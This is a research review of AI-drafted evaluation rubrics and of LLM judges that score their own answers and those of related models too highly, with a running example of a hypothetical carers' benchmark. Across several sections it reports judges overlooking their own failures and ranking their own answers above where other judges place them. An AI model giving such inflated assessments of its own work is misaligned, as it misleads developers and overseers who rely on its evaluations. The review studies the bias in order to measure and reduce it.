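Even the best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of the human criteria, although it drafted about 15 criteria per instruction and most human rubrics had only four to six. It also had some human help, since it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

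The annotators listed only essential requirements, so some of the criteria counted as "hallucinations" are sensible but optional. The matching rule is strict: two criteria match only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both. A model did the matching, and human experts agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200. A different rule would change the percentages, but it could not explain the 30-point loss when people marked with Gemini's criteria.

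The surplus criteria seem to be stricter and less relevant. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was to the user's request and how rigid it was. It gave the lowest necessity rating to 17.9% of the model-drafted criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. It gave the highest rigidity rating to 12.8% of the model-drafted criteria and 7.7% of the human-written ones. These ratings are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because a model made them.

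### Similar criteria, different demands

Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, draft rubrics for health questions and research tasks that already had human-written ones. Without examples, the model wrote criteria that shared few words with the human criteria and were only moderately similar in meaning. Its criteria were closer to the human ones in both wording and meaning when it first saw human rubrics for similar questions.

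Newer and larger models draft better criteria, but their similarity to human-written criteria is a poor guide to how useful they are. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B draft rubrics for 105 questions from HealthBench, a health benchmark with physician-written criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the models' criteria and the physicians' was about 0.5 with the similarity measure that Dhole and Agichtein use, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to follow logically from the other.

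Skalnes and colleagues therefore tried a more practical test. They took answers by GPT-5.6 Terra and had the same model rewrite each one, with as few changes as possible, to meet every criterion in the AI-drafted rubric. They then measured the net gain in physicians' criteria met, as a share of those the original answer had failed. For example, if the original failed four of the physicians' criteria and the rewrite failed three, the gain was one out of a possible four, or 25%.

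The gain was 11% with Opus 5's rubrics and not reliably above zero with those of the other two models. When the rewriting instead made answers fail every AI-drafted criterion, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before.

A strong model's answer already meets most of the criteria in both the AI-drafted rubric and the physicians' rubric. The AI-drafted criteria it fails are mostly for things the physicians never asked for. Skalnes and colleagues confirmed this by editing answers to satisfy one failed criterion at a time. For 82% to 87% of the failed AI-drafted criteria, the edit did not help the answer meet any more of the physicians' criteria. An AI-drafted rubric may therefore be good enough to identify a bad model but not to determine which of two good models is better, which a leaderboard of strong candidates requires.

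Two results give some reason to think the physicians' criteria are different from the AI-drafted ones but no better. Rewriting answers to meet the physicians' criteria did little for their scores on the AI-drafted rubrics either, and the physicians' criteria preferred physicians' own answers to deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time. Settling the question would take evidence about patients, or at least fresh expert judgements of the rewritten answers. Even so, a developer can't learn what physicians would think from the AI-drafted score alone.

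### Whether other models apply the criteria in the same way

A second judge is not a useful check if only the model that drafted the criteria can apply them consistently. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models from the GPT-4o generation wrote criteria for judging conversation, answers to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. For conversation and biomedical summaries, other models then scored the same texts using the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had written.

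Llama's criteria for conversation transferred well, and models' scores correlated at 0.67 to 0.90. GPT-4o's transferred less evenly, as models agreed about coherence (0.72 to 0.80) but much less about politeness (0.30 to 0.38). Models hardly agreed on biomedical summaries, where correlations for Llama's accuracy criterion ranged from −0.11 to 0.08.

The AI drafting may not have caused that. When the same models scored biomedical summaries with human-written criteria, their scores never correlated with human scores above 0.30. The models probably had too little biomedical knowledge to apply an accuracy criterion, whoever wrote it. Newer models may do better.

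Siro and colleagues also report that, when the models saw only a task description, between 67% and 92% of their distinct criteria matched a human one. These criteria were broad ones such as coherence and relevance, which are easy to match, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the high hallucination rates that Zhang and colleagues found. The percentage also doesn't measure how many human criteria the models missed.

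More specific criteria should be easier for different judges to apply. Skalnes and colleagues contrast a criterion that requires all relevant clinical facts, which a judge can apply only if it knows them, with one that requires the right dose of a painkiller for a user who weighs 50 kilograms. In the carers' benchmark, judges would need medical knowledge to apply "gives sound advice on sedatives" but hardly any to apply "does not recommend sedatives without a doctor's involvement". However, the details in a specific criterion can be wrong. If model A writes the wrong dose into a rubric, every judge that follows it will mark the correct dose as wrong.

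### Whether a model's criteria raise its own rank

These studies measure the quality of AI-drafted criteria, but few studies directly test whether a model ranks higher under criteria it wrote itself. In *RubricBench*, the judges drafted rubrics to choose between existing answers and were not ranked as candidates. Skalnes and colleagues assessed GPT-5.6 Terra using drafters from other developers. Their results make an advantage for the drafter plausible, because a rubric with many requirements that experts don't share could favor the habits of the model that wrote it, but they don't show how large that advantage would be.

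In *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), each model wrote its own rubric and used it to score every model's answers, including its own. But if a model scored highest, the cause could be either the criteria it wrote or how it applied them.

*GenRubric* (2026) has a more suitable set-up for detecting favouritism. It trains three Qwen3 models to draft rubrics and compares how AI-drafted and expert rubrics rank answers from eight models, four of which are also from the Qwen3 line. Its main measures, such as rank correlation, summarise how closely the two rankings agree overall. Detecting favouritism would require checking whether the four Qwen3 models in particular rank higher under rubrics drafted by a Qwen3 model than under expert rubrics.

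The charity could run a small version of the missing test. Models A, B and C would each write a rubric for the same 50 scenarios, and an unrelated judge would mark all three models' answers with all three rubrics. Suppose A leads B by five points under its own rubric but trails B by one point under each of the other two. The answers and the judge are the same, so the six-point swing must come from the rubrics. If it persisted across many scenarios, the charity would have good reason not to let A write the criteria alone.

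## How AI judges favour their own answers and those of related models

When model A scores the carers' benchmark and ranks itself first, it may be favouring its own answers, or it may have given the best advice. Counting how often A prefers its own answers can't show which is true, because an unbiased judge would also prefer them if they were the best.

Comparing A's marks with the advisers' marks doesn't show whether A favours itself either, since A may be too generous to every candidate. A test for self-preference therefore has to separate the extra credit a judge gives its own answers from the quality of those answers and from the judge's general leniency. Researchers have done this in several ways, which need different kinds of evidence and sometimes give different results for the same judge.

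### Counting the failures a judge overlooks

Quality is easiest to pin down when a program can check whether an answer meets a criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look only at criteria that an answer fails, and count how often the judge wrongly gives credit. They then compare the judge's error rate on its own answers with its average error rate on answers from other model families:

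self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge overlooks ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it overlooks

If A overlooks 30% of its own failures and 20% of B's and C's, its ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Twelve models from five families both answered and judged. The first dataset, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as to use no commas. The second, LiveCodeBench, supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether a candidate's code passed each one. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 health conversations. The table gives each judge's ratio, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

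| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
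| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
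| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |

Eight judges were clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench, six on HealthBench and only two on IFEval, but none on all three. On HealthBench, four judges were clearly below 1, meaning they overlooked their own failures less often than other models' failures.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and as a judge GPT-5 passed 128 of those failures, or 38%. It passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures on average, which gives its ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges on this dataset, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so choosing a judge by accuracy would have selected the one with the highest ratio.

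Part of the gap arises because GPT-5 writes good code, and the bugs that remain in good code tend to be hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared how GPT-5 judged its own code with how it judged code from one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (interval 3.07 to 12.80) and 12.33 against Qwen 3 235B. The original figure of 20 therefore probably overstates how much GPT-5 favours its own code, but a large difference remains. This difference could arise without any preference for its own work, because a model that misread a problem when writing the code may misread it again when judging the code, much as a drafting model repeats the mistakes in its own answer key.

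The ratio is also a poor guide to how far a leaderboard would move. Those 128 overlooked failures add about 2.3 percentage points to GPT-5's pass rate of 94%, while the same judge's errors add about 0.4 points to the average unrelated model's. (These figures ignore working code that GPT-5 wrongly failed.) On HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio was only 1.54, but it gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100 relative to its treatment of all twelve candidates. Models lose marks on far more of HealthBench's criteria, so a biased judge can add more points. Gemma 3 4B had the largest bonus, at 10.9 points.

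The IFEval result for GPT-5 is almost useless as evidence either way, because the model failed only 32 criteria. As a judge, it overlooked seven of those failures. If it had overlooked five, its ratio would have been about 1.05.

A very bad judge can also have a ratio near 1. Gemma 3 4B overlooked 99% of its own failures on IFEval and 96% of everyone else's, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04. A judge that looks fair at one setting may be unfair at another. With its default settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 on IFEval. When Pombal and colleagues set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose to between 1.55 and 1.63.

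### When models supply the right answer

A program cannot check most of HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five models, one from each family, as the correct verdict. No doctor judged these answers for the study, so a HealthBench ratio measures how far a judge's verdicts differ from those of other models when it marks its own answers.

The vote also included some of the judges being tested. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 1.00 when it was one of the five voters and 1.26 without its family's vote. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the other ten judges' ratios hardly changed. Errors shared by most of the voters would still count as correct verdicts.

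Several of the smaller HealthBench effects also depend on the comparison group. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's answers only with answers of similar quality, Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. GPT-5's ratio stayed well above 1, at 1.38, and those of the two Llama judges stayed well below 1. A HealthBench ratio between about 0.9 and 1.1 is therefore too weak a basis for calling a judge biased or fair.

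### Eight judges and the same answer

Another approach does without a correct verdict altogether. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Every judge ranks the same set of answers, and the measure, called Answer Rank Bias, is a subtraction:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank the other judges give the answer − rank its own model gives it

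If model A ranks its own answer second and seven other judges rank it fourth on average, A's bias toward its own answer is two places. The answer's quality doesn't affect this difference, because all the judges rank the same text. General leniency doesn't affect it either, because even a lenient judge can put only one answer first.

The study used eight models current in 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search platform. Each model then marked all eight answers to each question on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, without model names.

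On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average ranks in the table follow from the shifts and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Judge | Average rank from the others | Average rank from itself | Shift in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 (2.84–3.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 (2.12–2.33) |
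| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 (1.16–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 (0.92–1.02) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 (0.61–0.85) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 (0.58–0.79) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 (0.53–0.76) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 (0.23–0.42) |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers close to first, while the other judges placed them near the middle. Claude Opus 5 raised its own answers by less, but the other judges already ranked them second on average, and it put them first almost every time, so it could hardly have raised them further. Its smaller shift therefore doesn't show that it is a fairer judge than Sol.

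Raw marks would have given a different picture of self-preference, and a simple count of wins can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. It seems to mark strictly in general, but less strictly when the answers are its own. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons because its answers were weak, but it still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

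The choice of judge mattered much more than the medical specialty. Average shifts ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but differences that large among 30 specialties could easily have arisen by chance.

### Conversations, rubrics and names

Ansari and colleagues also had the eight models play the doctor in 200 scenarios from clinical teaching cases. A Mistral model, which took no other part in the study, played every patient. The judges ranked each set of conversations after two, four, six and eight turns.

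The average shift was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer. Sol's shift fell most, from 2.94 places to an average of 0.89. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps doctors' questions to a patient differ less from model to model than full written answers do, so a judge has less to favour. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for a benchmark that uses conversations, although the study left out scenarios in which a carer speaks for the patient.

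Two further checks changed how the judges worked but kept the original answers. In the first, the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, without the five criteria. The average shift was 1.26 places, much the same as before. This result is weak evidence about rubrics made up of specific criteria, because headings like "accuracy" and "completeness" leave a judge almost as free as no rubric at all. Ansari and colleagues therefore go too far when they take it, together with the earlier results on objective criteria, to suggest that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference.

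The second check labelled every answer to 200 of the questions with the name of the model that wrote it. The average shift fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names, as most developers would, therefore does almost nothing to prevent self-preference. Including both checks, the study used 13,760 judgements.

Ansari and colleagues published before their physician review was complete. Their measure shows that a judge ranks its own answer higher than the other models do, but it can't show whether a doctor would agree with the judge or with the other models. Each model also answered each question only once, and each judge ranked each set of answers once per condition.

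### Using human scores to separate bias from leniency

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do have people's scores to compare with. They fit a regression, which splits each mark a judge gives into parts:

judge's score = baseline + judge's general leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + self-bias, if the answer is its own + family bias, if a relative wrote it + adjustment for the quality being scored + error

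The human score represents the answer's quality, and the sensitivity describes how closely the judge's score follows it. Self-bias is whatever the judge regularly adds to the scores of its own answers beyond that. In the paper's illustration, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25, with the other terms at zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

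Nine models answered 596 prompts that asked for summaries or posed open questions. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models then judged them. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on whether they stuck to the source text. The overrating was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the scores were meant to measure was also small.

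The human scores make this design more persuasive than a vote of models, but they were noisy. Agreement between raters averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because nearly all the answers got high marks. If the human scores don't reflect that an answer is better, a judge's deservedly high score can show up in the regression as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from models in a family they had removed from the comparison, and found much the same pattern. They collected the judgements in November 2024, so the individual results are for models that few developers would now choose.

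### Why a judge might prefer its own answers

One proposed cause is self-recognition. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that a model's preference for its own text rises with its ability to identify that text. Pombal and colleagues tested this by asking nine open models whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, so judges were more lenient towards the answers they recognised but hardly favoured them. On IFEval, the difference was too small to be clear.

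This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. An answer that is typical of a model will be easy for that model to recognise, and it will probably also have the qualities that model scores highly. The experiment with names counts against the simplest theory, that judges promote answers because they know them to be their own. If that were true, telling judges which answers were theirs should have increased the effect, but it fell slightly. However, names might also prompt a judge to correct for favouritism, which could hide an increase.

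Another possible explanation is familiarity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own writing surprises it very little. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do. If predictability explained all of the bias, a judge would treat its own answers and equally predictable answers by other models alike. Pombal and colleagues checked the most predictable quarter of answers and found that the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (interval 1.10 to 2.61). It was 1.03 on HealthBench, and 0.94 on IFEval, with an interval that included 1. Predictability therefore can't fully explain the bias on code. On the other two datasets, little bias remained in this test.

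Length is a weaker explanation for self-preference. Judges favour long answers, and in the physicians' questions an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. But most judges do this, so length would raise an answer's rank whichever model was judging. Length is also not consistently linked to self-preference. Judges favoured themselves less on their longer answers to the physicians' questions but more in their longer conversations. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the judges' shortest answers to 5.32 for their longest, perhaps because mistakes in long code are harder to find.

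The best explanation for the blind rankings is that a model writes and marks with the same idea of a good answer. Suppose model A usually acknowledges a carer's tiredness in its opening sentence, while model B does so by offering to keep the advice short. When A marks whether each answer acknowledges her tiredness, it may readily credit its own and miss B's, even if it doesn't recognise who wrote either one.

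There is little direct evidence for the shared-taste explanation. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference for criteria tagged with the themes of communication and emergency referrals, where judges have more room for opinion. When a judge scored its own answer, its odds of overlooking a failure rose by a factor about 6.5 times as large for communication criteria as for untagged ones, but the interval runs from 1.1 to 38. Criteria with a separate tag for communication quality showed no such effect. Until someone varies only how much room a criterion leaves for opinion, shared taste remains a plausible explanation for results that the other explanations don't cover.

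### Relatives and preference leakage

If shared habits are the cause, a judge should also favour models with similar training. Pombal and colleagues calculated the same ratio for a judge's relatives, excluding the judge itself. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 overlooked GPT-oss-120B's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B's ratio for GPT-5 was 8.95, higher than its ratio for its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also favoured each other on code, with ratios of 1.62 and 1.70, but on HealthBench both were slightly below 1. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama and Mistral judges.

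Ansari and colleagues report that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't measure how much judges favoured related models alone. Still, the other results are enough evidence that a model from the same family is a poor substitute judge. If the charity replaced A with a smaller model from A's developer, much of the bias might remain.

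Models can also be related without sharing a developer. Companies often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and the new model picks up some of the older one's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) showed that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated. If C's developer had fine-tuned it on thousands of A's replies to carers, A might score C too highly for sounding like A. Because the two models came from different companies, the charity would assume that A was not biased towards C.

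Pombal and colleagues treat models from other families as unrelated, but they point out that most models probably share some training data or have learned from one another's output. If a judge also favours some of the supposedly unrelated models, the comparison group's error rate is too high and the self-preference ratio is too low. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for anyone to correct for this.

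### How much of the preference a judge deserves

The title of *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises the objection that a strong model often has good reason to prefer its own answer. A measure that treats every such preference as bias will penalise the best judges. Claude Opus 5, for example, preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other seven judges also put it first overall, so most of those preferences may well have been correct.

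Chen's group therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was objectively worse, and found that judges still tended to favour it. Eight of the twelve judges showed the same tendency on LiveCodeBench, where an answer that fails its tests deserves no credit for passing them, however good the model is in general.

The physicians' questions have no objective answers, so any one judge might be right about its own work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could have seen merits in its answers that seven other models missed. But the eight judges can't all be right, because the average place in any ranking of eight answers is 4.5, and they put their own answers in place 3.4 on average. Whichever ranking a panel of doctors would have chosen, the judges must have placed their own answers at least one place too high on average. This accounts for most of the 1.22 places, but identifying the judges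 at fault would take the physician review.

A small study of teaching shows that an AI judge can be right to prefer its own answers and still exaggerate how much better they are. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, compared feedback on programming exercises from OpenAI's o1 and from nine teaching assistants. Three of the researchers scored the feedback without knowing who had written it, and gave o1's 8.5 out of 10 and the teaching assistants' 7.9 on average. When o1 scored the same feedback, it rated its own higher than the researchers had and the teaching assistants' lower. Because o1 was the only model whose feedback was scored, the study can't show whether it would have been just as generous to another model's.

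## What happens when drafting and judging biases combine

Suppose model A writes the scenarios for the carers' benchmark and also judges the answers. Its drafting adds three points to its score, and its judging adds another three. The advisers would put A four points behind B, so neither bias alone would change the winner, but together they put A two points ahead. The combined bias could exceed six points if A's scenarios bring out a style in A's answers that A then scores too highly.

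To find out how the two biases combine, researchers need to measure bias when the model only drafts, when it only judges, and when it does both. Xu and colleagues, who found that texts written by a model favour that model in translation, made all three measurements.

### Each model first on its own benchmark

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 played every role. In the main experiment, each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that models know much less well than English: Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and calculated:

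self-bias = average rank a model gives itself − average rank the other two models give it

A negative figure means a model ranks itself higher than its peers do. Each column of ranks below shows the results on one model's benchmark, averaged over the four languages.

| Candidate | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
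| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude, for example, gave itself an average rank of 1.123, while the other two gave it 1.673 on average, a difference of −0.550. (The ranks are all below 2 because many translations got the same score, and tied translations seem to share the better rank.)

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Only one can be the best translator, so at least two benchmarks have the wrong leader. A fairer comparison judges each pair of models on the third model's benchmark. Claude's benchmark puts Gemini slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, Gemini's puts GPT-4.1 slightly ahead of Claude, and GPT-4.1's puts Gemini well ahead of Claude. These results fit a ranking of Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude last. Someone who used only Claude's benchmark would have picked the model that both other benchmarks ranked last.

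### Whether the biases reinforce each other

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of drafting alone by replacing the judge with MetricX-QE, a separate program built to score translations. They then isolated the effect of judging by replacing the model's texts with human-written ones from FLORES-200, a standard translation test.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
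| Drafting only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

For all three models, the bias was significantly larger when the model both drafted and judged than when it only drafted. Gemini's bias roughly doubled, Claude's grew almost sixfold, and GPT-4.1's rose by about a quarter. Xu and colleagues conclude that the drafting and judging biases compound.

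The middle row makes that conclusion less secure. Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves more when they only judged than when they both drafted and judged. If the two biases added up, the sums would be −0.426 for Gemini, −0.682 for GPT-4.1 and −0.396 for Claude. Only Claude's measured combined bias is larger than its sum.

Xu and colleagues warn that the judging-only figures are not directly comparable with the rest because the texts were different. The drafting-only figures have a similar problem, since a program that scores on a finer scale than six grades will produce fewer ties and therefore different ranks. The experiment does show that a model with both roles favours itself more than one that only drafts, but it doesn't show that writing the test as well makes a biased judge more biased, except perhaps in Claude's case.

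For a cleaner test, the charity could have A and C each write a set of scenarios and judge the answers to both sets. Suppose A trails B by four points when C does both jobs, and by one point when A takes over either the drafting or the judging. If the biases only add up, A should lead by two points when it does both. A lead of five would mean that the combination added three more points.

### Repetitive texts and a search for varied ones

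Xu and colleagues propose two reasons why a model does well on texts it wrote. The first is that it avoids writing what it can't translate. In the main experiment, the drafting model wrote a reference translation along with each text, which could steer it towards easy material. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without references, the translation error score rose from 2.73 to 8.49. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4.1 (4.76 to 5.33) and Claude (3.89 to 4.07). But leaving out the references did not remove the self-bias. On Bemba, the bias fell slightly for Gemini, to −0.515, and grew slightly for GPT-4.1 and Claude, to −0.253 and −0.763.

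The second reason, which they consider more fundamental, is that a model with a weak command of a language repeats a few patterns of its own. They compared the texts by their shared short strings of characters. Each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts, even though the drafting prompt varied the topic, length and style.

Some texts became incoherent. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. When Gemini translated this text, it dropped the repetition and produced a tidy sentence about phones being useful for "various other activities". Xu and colleagues suggest that such repairs give a model an advantage on its own faulty texts.

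There is little evidence for that. Of Gemini's 400 texts in Aymara and Bemba, 89 contained heavy repetition. The published percentages imply that Gemini's translations removed it from 12 of them, GPT-4.1's from eight and Claude's from five. A difference of four to seven texts can't explain much. None of Claude's own texts contained heavy repetition, yet Claude had the largest bias when it held both roles.

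Xu and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment with more varied texts. For each model and language, they took 200 texts and selected the 50 most similar to the model's other texts and the 50 least similar, then compared the self-bias on the two sets. The figures are averages for Aymara and Bemba.

| Model | Drafting only, similar texts | Drafting only, varied texts | Both roles, similar texts | Both roles, varied texts |
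|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.240 | −0.170 | −0.400 | −0.250 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.296 | −0.195 | −0.280 | −0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.205 | 0.045 | −0.685 | −0.600 |

When the models only drafted the benchmark, using more varied texts reduced the bias of all three and eliminated Claude's. The paper describes Claude's improvement as the most modest, but its own figures show it was the largest. When each model also did the judging, the improvement was clear for Gemini, small for Claude and not statistically significant for GPT-4.1. A developer can therefore reduce the drafting bias by writing four times as many texts as needed and keeping the most varied quarter, but much of the problem remains if the same model does the judging.

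### Results in English

The carers' scenarios would be in English, where the bias was much smaller. When the models wrote English texts and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias from drafting and judging combined ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the variety in all three models' English texts, which leaves none of the models with a very distinctive style.

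Repetitive drafting can explain only part of this result. In a test with human-written texts, judging bias also nearly vanished in this direction, falling to −0.11 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.10 for Claude. Reversing the direction also changes the language of the answers, and a judge may favour its own style mainly when the answer is in a language it writes fluently. If so, the result is less reassuring for a benchmark with English answers than it first appears.

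Bias is hard to detect in translation between two well-known languages. From Chinese to English, all three models scored at least 5.5 out of 6 on every benchmark, which left almost no room for a difference, but each model still gave itself the highest score.

A test using open-ended chat questions is closer to advice for carers. With English questions, self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude, but −0.205 for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, but this is true of only two of the three models. GPT-4.1's bias was almost the same in English, Korean (−0.208) and Bemba (−0.218), so its command of the language doesn't seem to have mattered. Its English figure is too large to dismiss, but the paper does not mark it as statistically significant, and it would be risky to rely on it.

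All three benchmarks also ranked three weaker models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, in the same order on Bemba, although GPT-4.1 gave Qwen a lower score than the other judges did. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that a strong model can safely benchmark much weaker ones. This use is reasonable, but none of the judges was a candidate here, so none had its own answers to favour.

The study's largest weakness is that it uses two peer models as a stand-in for the truth. Suppose Gemini really is the best translator, followed by GPT-4.1 and then Claude, and Gemini's benchmark gives exactly that order. The GPT-4.1 and Claude benchmarks each move their own model to first place and otherwise keep the correct order, so both rank Gemini second. Gemini's self-bias is then 1 − 2 = −1, even though its benchmark ranked it correctly. The size of any one model's bias is therefore doubtful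 without human scores. The finding that each model came first on its own benchmark does not depend on treating the peers as the truth.

### How a benchmark can agree with people and still get the top wrong

Xu and colleagues adapted their prompts from *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), which had a much more hopeful result. In that project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 test questions and scored the answers of up to 22 models from 1 to 6. Pombal and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

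Their measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the benchmark and the voters put in the same order. It was 0.857 in English and between 0.83 and 0.85 in Chinese, French and Korean. In translation, it was 0.790 against rankings by professional translators. The English test set cost about $5 to make, compared with $500 for one drawn from Arena visitors' questions.

Those are good results for the price, but the claim that the method outperforms standard benchmarks holds only in some comparisons. In all four languages, it did better than the average score on a set of multiple-choice tests. But averaging each model's rank instead of its score did better than the new method in English (0.887) and Chinese. In translation, all four existing metrics, applied to human-written texts, also did slightly better than the new method.

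Pombal and colleagues isolated the effect of drafting by keeping Claude as the judge and replacing the questions it had written with ones that Arena visitors had asked. In English, accuracy rose from 0.857 to 0.905, which removed a third of the disagreements with the voters. However, the human questions had an advantage because they came from the same website as the votes. In French, the model-written questions did slightly better.

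The method's success also suggests that it is sometimes reasonable to use one model for both drafting and judging, since separating the roles can mean using a worse judge. Of the 49 combinations of drafting model and judge tested in English, the most accurate used Claude for both. Qwen judges also often agreed better with the voters on questions written by Qwen models than on Claude's, perhaps because they more reliably gave verdicts in the required format on the Qwen questions.

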